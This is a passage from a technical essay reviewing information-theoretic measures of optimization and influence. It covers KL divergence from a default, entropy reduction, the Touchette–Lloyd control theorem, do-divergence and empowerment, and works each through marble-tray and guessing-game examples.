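In the last row of the table above, someone shakes the tilted tray until the marble is equally likely to be in any slot. The shaking scores 0.19 bits, although it steers the marble toward no particular slot and raises the entropy of its position. The score is positive whenever an observer could eventually detect the intervention from where the marble ends up, as they could here.

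One of Wentworth's readers preferred a uniform default in every case, partly for this reason. The KL divergence then equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy of the achieved distribution, so it grows as that distribution narrows. Shaking correctly scores zero. But the tilted tray now scores 0.21 bits before anyone has touched it, so the measure no longer separates what the optimizer did from what would have happened anyway.

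The same reader complained that moving a bell curve sideways can produce a large divergence without making the outcome any narrower, and doubted that this was optimization. Suppose a room's temperature varies around 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a heater moves the average to 20 degrees without changing the spread. The divergence for such a shift is

D(q‖p) = shift² ÷ (2 × standard deviation² × ln 2)

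which gives about 72 bits. The entropy doesn't change at all. Here I would side with KL divergence over the complaint, if the question is about steering, because a heater plainly steers the temperature of a room. The size of the number is harder to defend. A shift of 20 degrees scores four times as much as a shift of 10, and so does a shift of 10 degrees in a room whose temperature naturally varies half as much.

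KL divergence also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. On the level tray, a device that leaves the marble in slots 7 to 10 and one that leaves it in slots 13 to 16 both score 2 bits, although the first moves the marble only half as far on average (3 slots instead of 6). If the marble always stays in slot 1 by default, moving it to slot 2 and moving it to slot 16 both score infinity. tgbrooks gave a similar example with computer files. A program that replaces a random English word with the character "0" has an infinite divergence from one that leaves the word alone, yet the file gets only a few bytes smaller.

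Other measures handle such cases better. Fuge (2025), in *Measuring Distribution Distances*, includes how a measure behaves when two distributions do not overlap among the properties that matter when choosing a measure. The earth mover's distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 slot for the move to slot 2 and 15 slots for the move to slot 16. But computing it requires a distance between any two outcomes, which is easy to define for slots in a tray and hard to define for, say, the possible results of an election.

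The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted the outcome. A cat that sits on one end of the tray, so that the marble always rolls into the last four slots, scores the same 2 bits as a device built to put it there. A measure without a preference ordering has to treat the two alike if they change the probabilities in the same way. This is no drawback when measuring how much a system changes the world, but it means the score alone can't distinguish deliberate steering from a side effect.

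### Candidates for the default

Wentworth's proof works for any default, and he listed several for different purposes. The default can be uniformly random outputs. For a trained neural network, it can be the outputs of a randomly initialized network, and for a search, it can be the first candidates tried. It can also be what happens if the optimizer does nothing.

Different choices of default can give very different answers. Suppose a neural network has learned to run a search that is equally likely to leave the marble in any of slots 13 to 16. The marble stays in slot 1 if nothing acts on it. Untrained networks leave it in the upper half of the tray a quarter of the time, and the search's first guess is always in the upper half. For both the untrained networks and the first guess, all slots within the same half are equally likely.

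| Default | KL divergence | What the number compares |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 bits | The result and a random placement |
| No action | Infinite | The result and an untouched tray |
| Untrained network | 3 bits | The network after and before training |
| First guess of the search | 1 bit | The end of the search and its start |

A uniform default depends on how one lists the outcomes, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the list has only two entries, "last four slots" and "elsewhere", equal weights give the device 1 bit instead of 2. In *davidad's shortform*, davidad explains why ignorance alone does not justify equal weights. The symmetry of the situation supports them for a shuffled deck of cards, but an unknown year has no such symmetry, so the same argument makes no sense there.

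Taking no action is the most natural default for a machine with an off switch, but it often makes the default outcome certain and the score infinite. It can also be an odd baseline. A chess program that makes no moves loses on time, so any win would count as infinitely strong optimization.

Using the untrained network as the default measures the effect of training rather than the effect of the network. An untrained network might also do something drastic, and in that case a trained network that had learned to leave the tray alone could score highly. The base model is a similar default for a fine-tuned language model. Using a search's first guess as the default measures what the search adds, so a chess program whose first candidate move is already the best one scores zero, however well it plays.

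A physical system may have several reasonable defaults, even for a single purpose. Altair's *Draft* considers the rocket that brings samples back to Earth from another planet. Someone who knows nothing about the rocket could spread the probability evenly over a region of space containing both planets. Someone who knows how much fuel it carries could count only outcomes that release that much energy. Someone who also knows the launch site could count only the orbits that pass through it. Altair generally advises using the highest-entropy distribution consistent with what one knows. He accepts that this leaves no single objective baseline, and that the more one assumes about a system, the less surprising its results become.

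### Facts about the world or about the observer

Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued in 2023 over whether it is acceptable for a measure to depend on a default. They were discussing Yudkowsky's measure, but the argument applies equally to KL divergence, which needs the same default.

Garrett Baker objected that learning how a system works should not make it less of an optimizer. He argued that if optimization is measured by surprise, someone who writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to say that it optimizes nothing. Altair replied that the surprise is measured assuming there is no optimizer, so the programmer can be certain of the result and still ask how surprising it would have been without one.

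Baker was not satisfied, and compared the approach to defining an atom by how much better the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which might pick out atoms but would be a poor basis for atomic theory. Altair answered that the move up an ordering defines optimization, and the bits only measure how much of it there is, as length measures how much of an object there is. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's measure, but it doesn't work for KL divergence, which has no ordering and so can define optimization only as departure from the default.

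Another commenter thought that choosing the default was "the entire problem, basically". For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default that makes tacos improbable in deserts gives the right answer, but knowing how improbable they are requires already knowing most of what makes them hard to get. The commenter expected a correct default to exist but to depend on both the world and the observer, which is why it is so hard to specify.

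The most concrete reply was an example about a room-tidying robot. Suppose its builder is confident that the room would stay untidy without it, and puts the probability of a tidy room by default at 1/2,048. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. The score measures the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, not uncertainty about the robot, and it rises if the builder becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy. Anyone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds can instead set up the messy room many times, with and without the robot, and record the results.

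This answers much of the worry about beliefs, since anyone can check the frequencies in an experiment. But if the room stays untidy in all of 1,000 trials without the robot, the true probability of a tidy room could still be 0.3% or one in a billion, so the data support a score of at least about 8 bits and set no upper limit. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the same messy room. If the trials were identical atom for atom and the laws of physics were deterministic, the room would end up the same way every time without the robot, and the divergence could only be zero or infinite. Any score in between depends on how much the experimenter lets the trials vary.

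One participant hoped to avoid probabilities by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of anyone's beliefs about it. Under this proposal, a system undergoes optimization when the complexity of its state falls. The participant was still working through the mathematics.

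A later commenter argued that every measure needs a default. If a list of outcomes has "the laws of physics continue to hold" at the top, followed by a vast number of ways they might break, and every entry counts equally, then anything that leaves physics alone looks like a superb optimizer. The commenter predicted that people who tried to avoid a default would end up using a hidden one and calling it objective. That is certainly true of counting states, which amounts to using a uniform default.

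It is also hard to construct a default for a familiar optimizer. Yudkowsky once described a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky did not know. He could not predict any of the turns, but he could predict that they would arrive. A natural default has the friend turning at random at each junction, which is not what Yudkowsky expected. To get that default, he has to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping everything else he knows about cars and streets. A critic suspected that a general procedure for this would need to detect agents first, in which case the measure could not be used to find them.

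Altair did not find the forgetting so strange. When he admires a friend's competence, he compares what the friend did with what he imagines a typical person would have done in the same situation. For cases where it is unclear what to remove, he suggested comparing the system's path with an average over all the paths it could have taken. The optimizer's own path is part of that average but makes little difference to it, so nobody has to find and remove the optimizer. The average still requires a weight for every path, which Altair accepted because he thinks optimization is only meaningful relative to some expectation.

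## Entropy reduction and the information a controller uses

A measure can avoid imagining a world without the optimizer by comparing the environment with its own earlier state. Let X be the state before the optimizer acts, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. The proposal is

strength = H(X) − H(Y)

On the level tray, the marble device scores 4 − 2 = 2 bits. The formula does not require ranking the slots, and an experimenter can estimate both entropies by recording the marble's position before and after each of many trials.

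The measure still needs a starting distribution, which can greatly affect the score. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so the starting entropy is 0 and the score can never be positive, even for a program that always wins. The measure also needs a list of states. Suppose the marble has a painted stripe that always faces up at the start, and the device leaves it facing in any of 16 directions with equal probability. If the state includes the stripe's direction, the entropy rises from 4 bits to 6, and the device scores −2 bits for the same work.

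Another problem is that environments change by themselves. If the marble is in a bowl instead of a tray, it rolls to the bottom from any starting point, and its entropy falls from 4 bits to 0 without any intervention. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves a theorem that helps to separate what the environment does from what a controller achieves by observing it. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged that control takes more than low entropy, but regarded the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite, since a controller has to bring a system from many possible states into a few.

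In their work, the controller has to reduce the entropy H(Y), the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know what the controller did. If a device picks a slot at random and puts the marble there, anyone who reads the device's log knows where the marble is. But H(Y) is still 4 bits, so the device hasn't reduced the entropy by this measure.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose its actions. Under a blind policy, the action A is independent of the state X, so the mutual information I(X;A) is zero. Under a sighted policy, the action depends on the state. Control engineers call the first open-loop control, as with a hand brake, and the second closed-loop control, as with a thermostat.

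Let B, the blind maximum, be the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. The theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

If a policy lowers entropy by k bits more than B, its actions must carry at least k bits of information about the starting state.

The device that checks a tossed coin and turns it over if it shows tails reaches this limit. Turning the coin over or leaving it alone without looking can't make it more predictable, so B is 0. The device gains 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. If it misreads one toss in ten, the coin ends up tails a tenth of the time, and the information and the fall in entropy are both 0.53 bits. If the coin lands tails only a fifth of the time, the same faulty sensor supplies 0.36 bits of information, but entropy falls by only 0.25 bits.

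Four years later, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a proof that treats a sighted policy as a mixture of blind ones. Pick out the trials in which the policy happened to take a particular action a. In those trials, the starting states have the distribution p(x|a), and everything that follows is just what would happen if a blind policy always took action a from that distribution. B is the maximum over all blind policies and all starting distributions, so

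H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B

The same holds for every action the policy takes. Averaging over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

Knowing the action cannot, on average, make the result more uncertain, so H(Y) is at least as large as H(Y|A), and

H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ B

Adding I(X;A), which equals H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides completes the proof.

The proof from 2000 was more physical, adding variables until the system, the controller and their surroundings together formed a closed system with constant total entropy. Any entropy the system loses must then be gained elsewhere, so the measure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the boundary includes everything, the entropy cannot fall.

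### A guessing game

Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. If not, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

To find B, suppose the player always enters 11111. Any output other than 00000 reveals which string the computer picked, while 00000 could have come from either 00000 or 11111. A fixed guess therefore merges at most two strings into one and cannot remove more than 1 bit of entropy. It removes exactly 1 bit if the computer picks 00000 or 11111 with equal probability, so B = 1. Guessing at random would not help, because a random choice of action never lowers entropy by more than the best single action.

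If the player sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last, the guess is right half the time. The output is 00000 with probability 17/32, and each of the other 15 strings ending in 0 has probability 1/32. The output therefore has 2.83 bits of entropy, a fall of 2.17. Subtracting B shows that the player must have had at least 1.17 bits of information; the player actually had 4. The table gives the results for players who see more or fewer bits and guess 1 for the rest.

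| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Fall in entropy | Information the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

Touchette and Lloyd summed up their result by saying that each bit of information can lower a system's entropy by at most one bit more than is possible without it. This limit holds for the total reduction but not for each successive bit. In the game, the first bit the player sees lowers the entropy by 0.09 bits, while the fifth lowers it by 2.83.

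An observer who can choose the starting distribution can get a better bound for the player who sees four bits. If the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1, the player is always right. The entropy then falls from 4 bits to 0, and the theorem guarantees 3 bits of information. The observer can also record the player's guesses and use H(Y|A) instead of H(Y), which skips one of the inequalities in the proof. This gives a bound of 3.06 bits even when all 32 strings are possible. But an observer who has both the guesses and the strings can usually calculate the mutual information directly, so the original bound is most useful when the actions are hidden.

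The converse of the theorem is false. A player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each one has 5 bits of information but is never right, so the entropy doesn't fall at all. A small fall in entropy is therefore no evidence that a policy is blind.

### Why the blind maximum covers every start

Calculating B for the actual starting distribution alone doesn't work, though it would be easier. A harsher version of the game shows why. In this version, a wrong guess makes the computer randomly output one of the 31 strings other than 00000.

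Suppose the computer picks between two strings with equal chances, so the starting entropy is 1 bit. A player who can see which one it picked always gets 00000, removing 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. The best blind player is wrong half the time and leaves 3.48 bits, so the entropy rises by 2.48 bits. If we used −2.48 for B, the limit for the sighted player would be −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, which is wrong because that player removes 1 bit.

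The mistake arises because a sighted player's guess depends on the string, so each guess is made from a narrower starting distribution than the blind player's. A blind player can also be right every time if the starting distribution contains a single string. B is 0 in this game over all starting distributions, and the sighted player's result equals the limit.

*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) misstates the theorem as a limit on how far a controller can get below the lowest final entropy that open-loop control can reach. In the harsher game, a player with only 1 bit of information gets 3.48 bits below that minimum. Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper states the theorem correctly, but it also defines a controller's efficiency as this difference divided by the information, which is 348% here.

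Covering every start means that a single powerful action can make the theorem useless. Suppose the original game also has a reset key that makes the output 00000 whatever string the computer picked. A blind player who presses it can remove all 5 bits, so B is 5 and no fall in entropy can show that a player had information. This is true even for a player who is always right and never presses the key.

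### Holding a system steady

If every available action increases uncertainty, B is negative, and a controller needs information just to stop the entropy from rising. The example in both of Touchette and Lloyd's papers is the logistic map, a simple rule that produces chaotic behaviour:

next x = r·x·(1 − x)

When r is about 3.78, the distance between neighbouring values of x grows by an average factor of about 1.5 at each step, so the uncertainty about x increases by 0.59 bits. A controller can hold x near a target by slightly adjusting r whenever x comes close. The theorem implies that the controller needs at least about 0.59 bits of information per step to do this. It cannot confine x to a region narrower than about 1.5 times the precision of its sensor.

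Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets. The controller came close to the theoretical limit when the sensor rounded its readings, but did noticeably worse when the sensor had Gaussian noise.

The loss arises partly because a controller that fully corrects for a noisy reading adds the noise to the system. In a simpler system where the sensor noise is as large as the variation the controller is meant to remove, the sensor supplies half a bit of information, but correcting for the whole reading does not lower the entropy. Correcting for only half the reading, a feedback gain of one half, lowers it by the full half bit.

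The chaotic example also shows a weakness of entropy reduction as a measure of strength. Once the controller has x under control, the spread of x is the same before and after each step, so H(X) − H(Y) is zero, even though x would soon drift away without the controller. The theorem is more informative than the score here, because it still implies that the controller uses at least 0.59 bits per step.

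Applying the theorem to a long run of actions is harder. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives the limit for a single closed-loop action, but for repeated actions it reports similar results only for the physical entropy of physical systems. Adding up the information at every step doesn't give a valid limit in general, because the sum leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action, so some strategies may exceed it (*Information based approach to stochastic control problems*). For continuous control, the 2004 paper conditions everything on what the controller has already done, so that only new information counts.

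### Cutting the link between observation and action

Wentworth's do-divergence theorem replaces the blind maximum with a default that comes from the system's own behaviour. Keep the overall frequencies of the system's actions the same, but make the actions independent of what it observes. If O is the observation, p(Y) the achieved distribution and p_cut(Y) the distribution of outcomes once the link is cut, then

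D(p(Y)‖p_cut(Y)) ≤ I(O;A)

The name comes from the notation do(A), which marks a variable that someone has set from outside.

The proof uses the textbook result that KL divergence cannot increase when two distributions pass through the same channel. The joint distribution of observation and action is p(O,A) with the link intact and p(O)·p(A) with the link cut. The KL divergence between these is I(O;A), by a standard definition of mutual information. The observation and action produce the outcome through the same channel in both cases, so the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions is at most I(O;A).

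The theorem applies to Maxwell's demon, a 19th-century thought experiment in which a creature opens and closes a door between two halves of a box of gas until all the molecules are on one side. A demon that operated the door equally often without looking would leave each molecule equally likely to be on either side. The divergence is then about 1 bit per molecule, so the demon needs about 100 bits of information to sort 100 molecules.

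In the original guessing game, after the link is cut, the player still enters strings ending in 1, each equally often, but the first four bits are independent of the computer's string. The output is then 00000 with probability 1/16 instead of 17/32. The divergence is 1.64 bits, so the player, who sees four bits, must have at least 1.64 bits of information. If the computer picks only strings ending in 1, the divergence is 4 bits, which is the amount of information the player actually has. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gave 1.17 and 3 bits for the same two cases.

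This default is also easier to produce than most. An experimenter can record a system's actions in one set of trials and replay them in another with different observations. The experimenter does not need to search over starting distributions or decide what the world would be like without the system.

As a measure of strength, however, do-divergence leaves out anything a system achieves without observing. If a player always presses the reset key, the output is always 00000, but cutting the link changes nothing, so the score is zero. A system can also get a positive score for failing. The player who enters the opposite of every bit scores about 0.01 bits, because avoiding the right answer every time also takes information. Do-divergence therefore measures only the part of a system's effect on the outcome that comes from its observations.

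### A password worth a million bits

These bounds seem to conflict with examples in which a little information gives someone enormous control. In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*, Wentworth conjectured that each extra bit of observation allows at most one extra bit of optimization. He gave a system a random goal and measured optimization by how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome, taking the largest mutual information between the two that any way of choosing actions could produce.

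In his first example, the action and the observation are each one bit, and the outcome is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. When the observation is a fair coin flip that the system cannot see, the outcome is also a fair coin flip, whatever the system does. If the system can see the observation, it can produce whichever outcome its goal requires. One bit of observation therefore increases its optimization from 0 bits to 1, as conjectured.

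A channel locked by a password is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the channel can carry a million-bit message, but outputs 0 unless the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password conveys about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who knows it conveys about a million bits. Wentworth credited a commenter, Yair Halberstadt, with the attempts that led to this example.

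Observing a single bit can add arbitrarily many bits of optimization. Suppose a switch is randomly set to odd or even, and a million-bit number gets through only if its parity matches the switch. A sender who sees the switch can convey 999,999 bits, using the remaining bit to match it. If the sender can't see the switch, messages fail half the time, so they convey about 500,000 bits on average. Seeing the switch therefore adds about half a million bits of optimization, and the gain grows without limit as the number gets longer.

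Both earlier theorems hold, because they limit different quantities. To apply the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, suppose a message with the right password overwrites a register of a million random bits, and a wrong one leaves the register unchanged. A sender who knows the password and always sends the same message lowers the register's entropy by a million bits. A blind sender could do this too if the password were always the same, and B covers that starting distribution, so B is already a million bits. Under the theorem, the whole fall in entropy is therefore due to the lock.

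For the same sender, do-divergence compares the chance that the message gets through with the link intact and with it cut. With the link intact, the message always gets through. With the link cut, the sender enters an unrelated password, and the message gets through once in 2⁵⁰ tries. The divergence is therefore 50 bits, the length of the password. It doesn't depend on the length of the message, because the sender with the link cut still sends the same message.

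Fifty bits of information made it 2⁵⁰ times more likely that a channel would open, and that channel can carry a million bits of further choices. Do-divergence measures this change in probability, while Wentworth's conjecture was about the number of results the sender could choose between.

One objection to the password example is that building the lock took a great deal of optimization, which the password holder only inherits. This may be a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't make the effect of using the password any smaller. The same applies to the few lines of code that start a superintelligence.

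### Goals that do not lower entropy

Many goals have little to do with low entropy. Someone who shuffles cards or generates passwords wants high entropy. A heater can warm a room by 10 degrees without making its temperature any more predictable. A good poker player has to mix bluffs with honest bets, because opponents can exploit a predictable player.

Low entropy can also mean failure. In the original password example, the output is almost always 0 when the sender is guessing, so its entropy is close to zero. If the sender knows the password and picks messages at random, the output has a million bits of entropy. Entropy reduction alone would therefore rate guessing far above knowing the password.

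Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged objectives other than reducing entropy. Some applications call for mixing a system up, and one could instead minimize the divergence from a target distribution. Their case for entropy is strongest when a controller has to bring a system into a small set of states from many possible starting points. Outside such cases, these other objectives rule out entropy reduction as a general measure of optimization strength. Wentworth's split of expected utility into an entropy term and a mismatch with a target supports the same conclusion, because lowering entropy addresses only one of the two terms.

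Simply replacing the fall in entropy with the rise in expected utility doesn't fix the theorem. The blind maximum would then cover every combination of starting state and action, including the one with the largest rise. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no policy could beat that maximum, and the theorem would never show that a policy had any information. Entropy avoids this problem because a mixture of predictable cases can be unpredictable.

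A theorem from a 2026 research fellowship at Dovetail replaces low entropy with closeness to a goal distribution. For each starting state, the goal g specifies how likely each outcome should be. A policy's loss is the average of D(g‖q) over the starting states, where q is the distribution of outcomes the policy achieves from that state. If a policy meets the goal exactly, then

I(X;A) ≥ the lowest loss of any blind policy

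The proof is similar to the one for do-divergence. Cutting the link between state and action makes the policy blind, and the resulting loss cannot exceed the information that was cut. The best blind policy does at least as well as this one. When a policy only comes close to the goal, the theorem adds a correction that weakens the bound.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent's task is to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. Staying at home counts as failure. The goal distribution gives success a probability of 1 in both kinds of weather. The best blind policy tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and its loss is 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The theorem still guarantees that the agent has some information if it succeeds 99% of the time.

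The Touchette–Lloyd theorem guarantees nothing here. A blind agent can remove the full bit of entropy by staying at home every day, which makes failure certain, and no agent can remove more.

The new bound is also easier to compute, at least when every outcome the goal asks for is possible. A procedure starts by giving every action the same probability, then adjusts these probabilities repeatedly to approach the best blind policy, with a known limit on the remaining error. It requires the rules of the environment and the probabilities of the starting states, but no search over starting distributions.

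The loss behaves oddly, though. An agent that takes the umbrella every day succeeds half the time, just as it would by tossing a coin, but its loss is infinite because it never succeeds on dry days. The theorem also reintroduces a goal, which a measure without preferences was supposed to avoid. It requires more than a preference ordering, because someone has to specify how probable each outcome should be.

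### Information in an optimal policy

These theorems all concern information about the current state, such as today's weather or the string the computer picked. To act well, a system may also need information about how its environment works. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much of this information an optimal policy contains.

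Their environment has n states, and the agent can take any of m actions in each. Each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities, which are unknown at first, and all possible sets of probabilities are equally likely. Some states bring more reward than others. If we learn which policy earns the most reward in this environment, we gain exactly

n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment's probabilities. With 10 states and 4 actions, this comes to 20 bits.

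The proof relies on symmetry. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that pick one action for each state. For any two of these policies, swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ turns an environment where the first is best into one where the second is best. Each policy is therefore best in the same share of possible environments. Ties have zero probability, so learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

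The result holds for total reward over a limited time, discounted reward (where later rewards count for less) and long-run average reward. If only the first step counts, every state must be a possible starting point. The result also holds for unequal starting beliefs, provided they are symmetric across actions. But the policy must be exactly optimal, deterministic and memoryless, and it must be based on the full state. Harwood and colleagues leave relaxing these conditions to future work.

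The information is what an observer can infer about the environment from knowing that the policy is optimal. The agent need not contain it as an explicit model. A policy picked at random has just as long a description but provides no information about the environment.

The theorem can be applied without knowing the rewards, because the number of bits is the same for every reward function that isn't constant. For the same reason, this number cannot measure optimization strength. The theorem also covers the reversed rewards, under which the worst policy becomes the best, so the policy that earns the least reward carries exactly as many bits about the environment as the one that earns the most.

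## Measuring influence and self-maintenance instead of results

A machine that can put the marble in any of several slots on request has power over the tray even while nobody is using it. KL divergence is zero for the idle machine, because the marble ends up wherever it would have gone anyway. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a quantity that counts this unused power. They wanted a general substitute for the goals that designers write by hand for each task, and noticed that many different goals amount to having more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around and reproduce, money gives a person more choices, and Othello players tend to do better with more moves available.

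### Empowerment

Let A be an action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ the state afterwards. Then

empowerment = the largest I(A;S′) over all distributions of A

The mutual information depends on how often the system takes each action. Empowerment is its maximum over all possible action frequencies, so it doesn't depend on how often the system actually takes each one. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to later states, which is the most information, on average, that someone could send by choosing an action and letting a receiver observe the later state.

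Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, explain that the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different states the system can reach if every action has one certain result. A device with four buttons, one for each of slots 13 to 16, therefore has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, even if nobody ever presses a button. This counts only button presses as actions. If pressing nothing is a fifth action that leaves the marble in a random slot, empowerment rises to 2.10 bits.

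When results are uncertain, a standard procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. Suppose the marble starts in slot 1, and a single button sends it to slot 16 but works only half the time. The other action is to wait, which leaves the marble where it is. The calculation starts by giving both actions a probability of 1/2 and then repeats three steps:

1. For each action, find the KL divergence of its results from the average results of all the actions. At first this is 0.42 bits for waiting and 0.21 bits for pressing.
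2. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The probability of pressing falls to 46% after one round and settles at 40%. At 40%, both divergences are 0.32 bits, which is the empowerment.

### Potential and exercised influence

Empowerment measures potential influence. To measure exercised influence in the same units, we can calculate I(A;S′) for the actions the system actually takes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases with one definition, which takes the maximum over a set of possible agents. If the set contains only one agent, the result is that agent's exercised influence. The table shows both quantities alongside KL divergence from the level tray, again counting only the buttons as actions.

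| Device | Empowerment | Exercised influence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, never pressed | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four buttons, pressed equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four buttons, always the one for slot 16 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| No buttons, always puts the marble in slot 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The first device could do a lot but does nothing. The last one steers the marble as strongly as the tray allows but has zero empowerment, because it can do only one thing. (If its power switch counts as an action, its empowerment is 0.83 bits.) So empowerment can be far above or far below the amount of actual steering.

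Exercised influence doesn't measure steering either. The third device scores zero because its action never varies, so we learn nothing new from the marble's position about which button someone pressed. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a person pursues each goal by a fixed rule, the exercised influence equals how much an observer could learn about which goal the person had. The observer learns nothing if the person always wants slot 16, but learns 2 bits if the person is equally likely to want any of the four slots and presses the right button.

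They call this quantity goal revelation. Wentworth maximized the same kind of quantity in the password example. Their main theorem puts the measures in order:

floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ exercised influence ≤ empowerment

The floor rises with the probability that a person would reach each possible goal on a list if they tried. It requires the goals to be mutually exclusive and to have equal prior probabilities. Intuitively, if people usually achieve their goals, an observer can usually infer the goal from the result.

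The inequalities don't hold in reverse. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which controls work. Under one robot policy, the person can't reach any of the goals but can flip one of seven unrelated switches, or none, at each step. These eight options per step give an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Under another policy, the switches don't work and the person can reach every goal, but empowerment is only 3.70 bits.

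Goal revelation has a limitation too, because it doesn't measure whether people achieve the goals they pursue. Suppose a person uses an interface to pursue one of two equally likely goals. The interface produces the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that pursuing each goal produces the other's result, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

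Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, designed to exclude both problems. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of the environments.

The seven switches are a serious objection to using empowerment to represent people's ability to get what they want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) rejects empowerment for a similar purpose because, although it requires no assumptions about rewards, a loss of empowerment doesn't show what a person can still attain. But when empowerment is used to measure influence without preferences, it should count the switches, because excluding them would require knowing that nobody cares about them.

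Abel and colleagues prove a separate limit that applies to exercised influence. They define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions. If an agent and its environment take turns sending one-bit signals, ten each, the agent's exercised influence and plasticity cannot add up to more than 10 bits, because both are parts of the mutual information between all the actions and all the observations. Low exercised influence may therefore mean that a system spent the exchange reacting to its environment, rather than that it was weak.

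### What empowerment takes as given

Empowerment can be measured without a preference ordering or a default distribution, but this requires a list of actions, a model of what each action leads to, a time horizon and a choice of what to observe at the end. The intervention sets the actions freely, regardless of what the system would normally do. The system's boundary determines what counts as an action, as in the power switch example.

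Klyubin and colleagues measured S′ at the agent's own sensors. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the effect, it doesn't count towards the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can detect it. If the marble device's only sensor is the lamp that shows which half of the tray holds the marble, all four buttons give the same reading and empowerment is zero. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that, when the results of actions are certain, empowerment at the sensors can never exceed empowerment over the states themselves. The states seem the better choice for measuring effects on the world, since a system can change things it cannot perceive.

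Someone still has to choose which features of the state to include. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as selecting the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control, which comes close to specifying what the agent cares about. The choice of resolution also matters. If the marble could stop at any point along a groove, the number of reachable positions would be infinite, so the calculation adds sensor noise to keep the capacity finite. For one continuous variable, halving the typical size of the noise increases the capacity by at most 1 bit.

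Changing the horizon can change comparisons as well as scores. Suppose that at each step a device can move the marble one slot left or right, or leave it alone. After one step, a marble that started in slot 1 could be in two places (1 bit) and one that started in slot 8 could be in three (1.58 bits). After 15 steps, both could be in any of the 16 slots, so the central position no longer has an advantage.

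*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) criticises empowerment's horizon as arbitrary and describes two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. Measuring influence over the whole path, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, is one way to fix this. The 2019 paper instead proposes averaging the best reward an agent could get under each of many possible reward functions. This reintroduces preferences, since someone has to specify how likely each reward function is.

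Empowerment also depends on what the system is assumed to know before it acts. A device that can turn over a tossed coin, but can't see which side is up, has an empowerment of 0. If we calculate it separately for each starting side, it is 1 bit in both cases. Observations made between actions can also increase empowerment. If the coin is tossed halfway through a sequence of actions, a policy that responds to how it lands can fully control the final side, while a policy fixed in advance has no control over it. Salge and colleagues considered only policies fixed in advance, to simplify the calculation, and expected feedback to make little difference in most settings.

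### Semantic information

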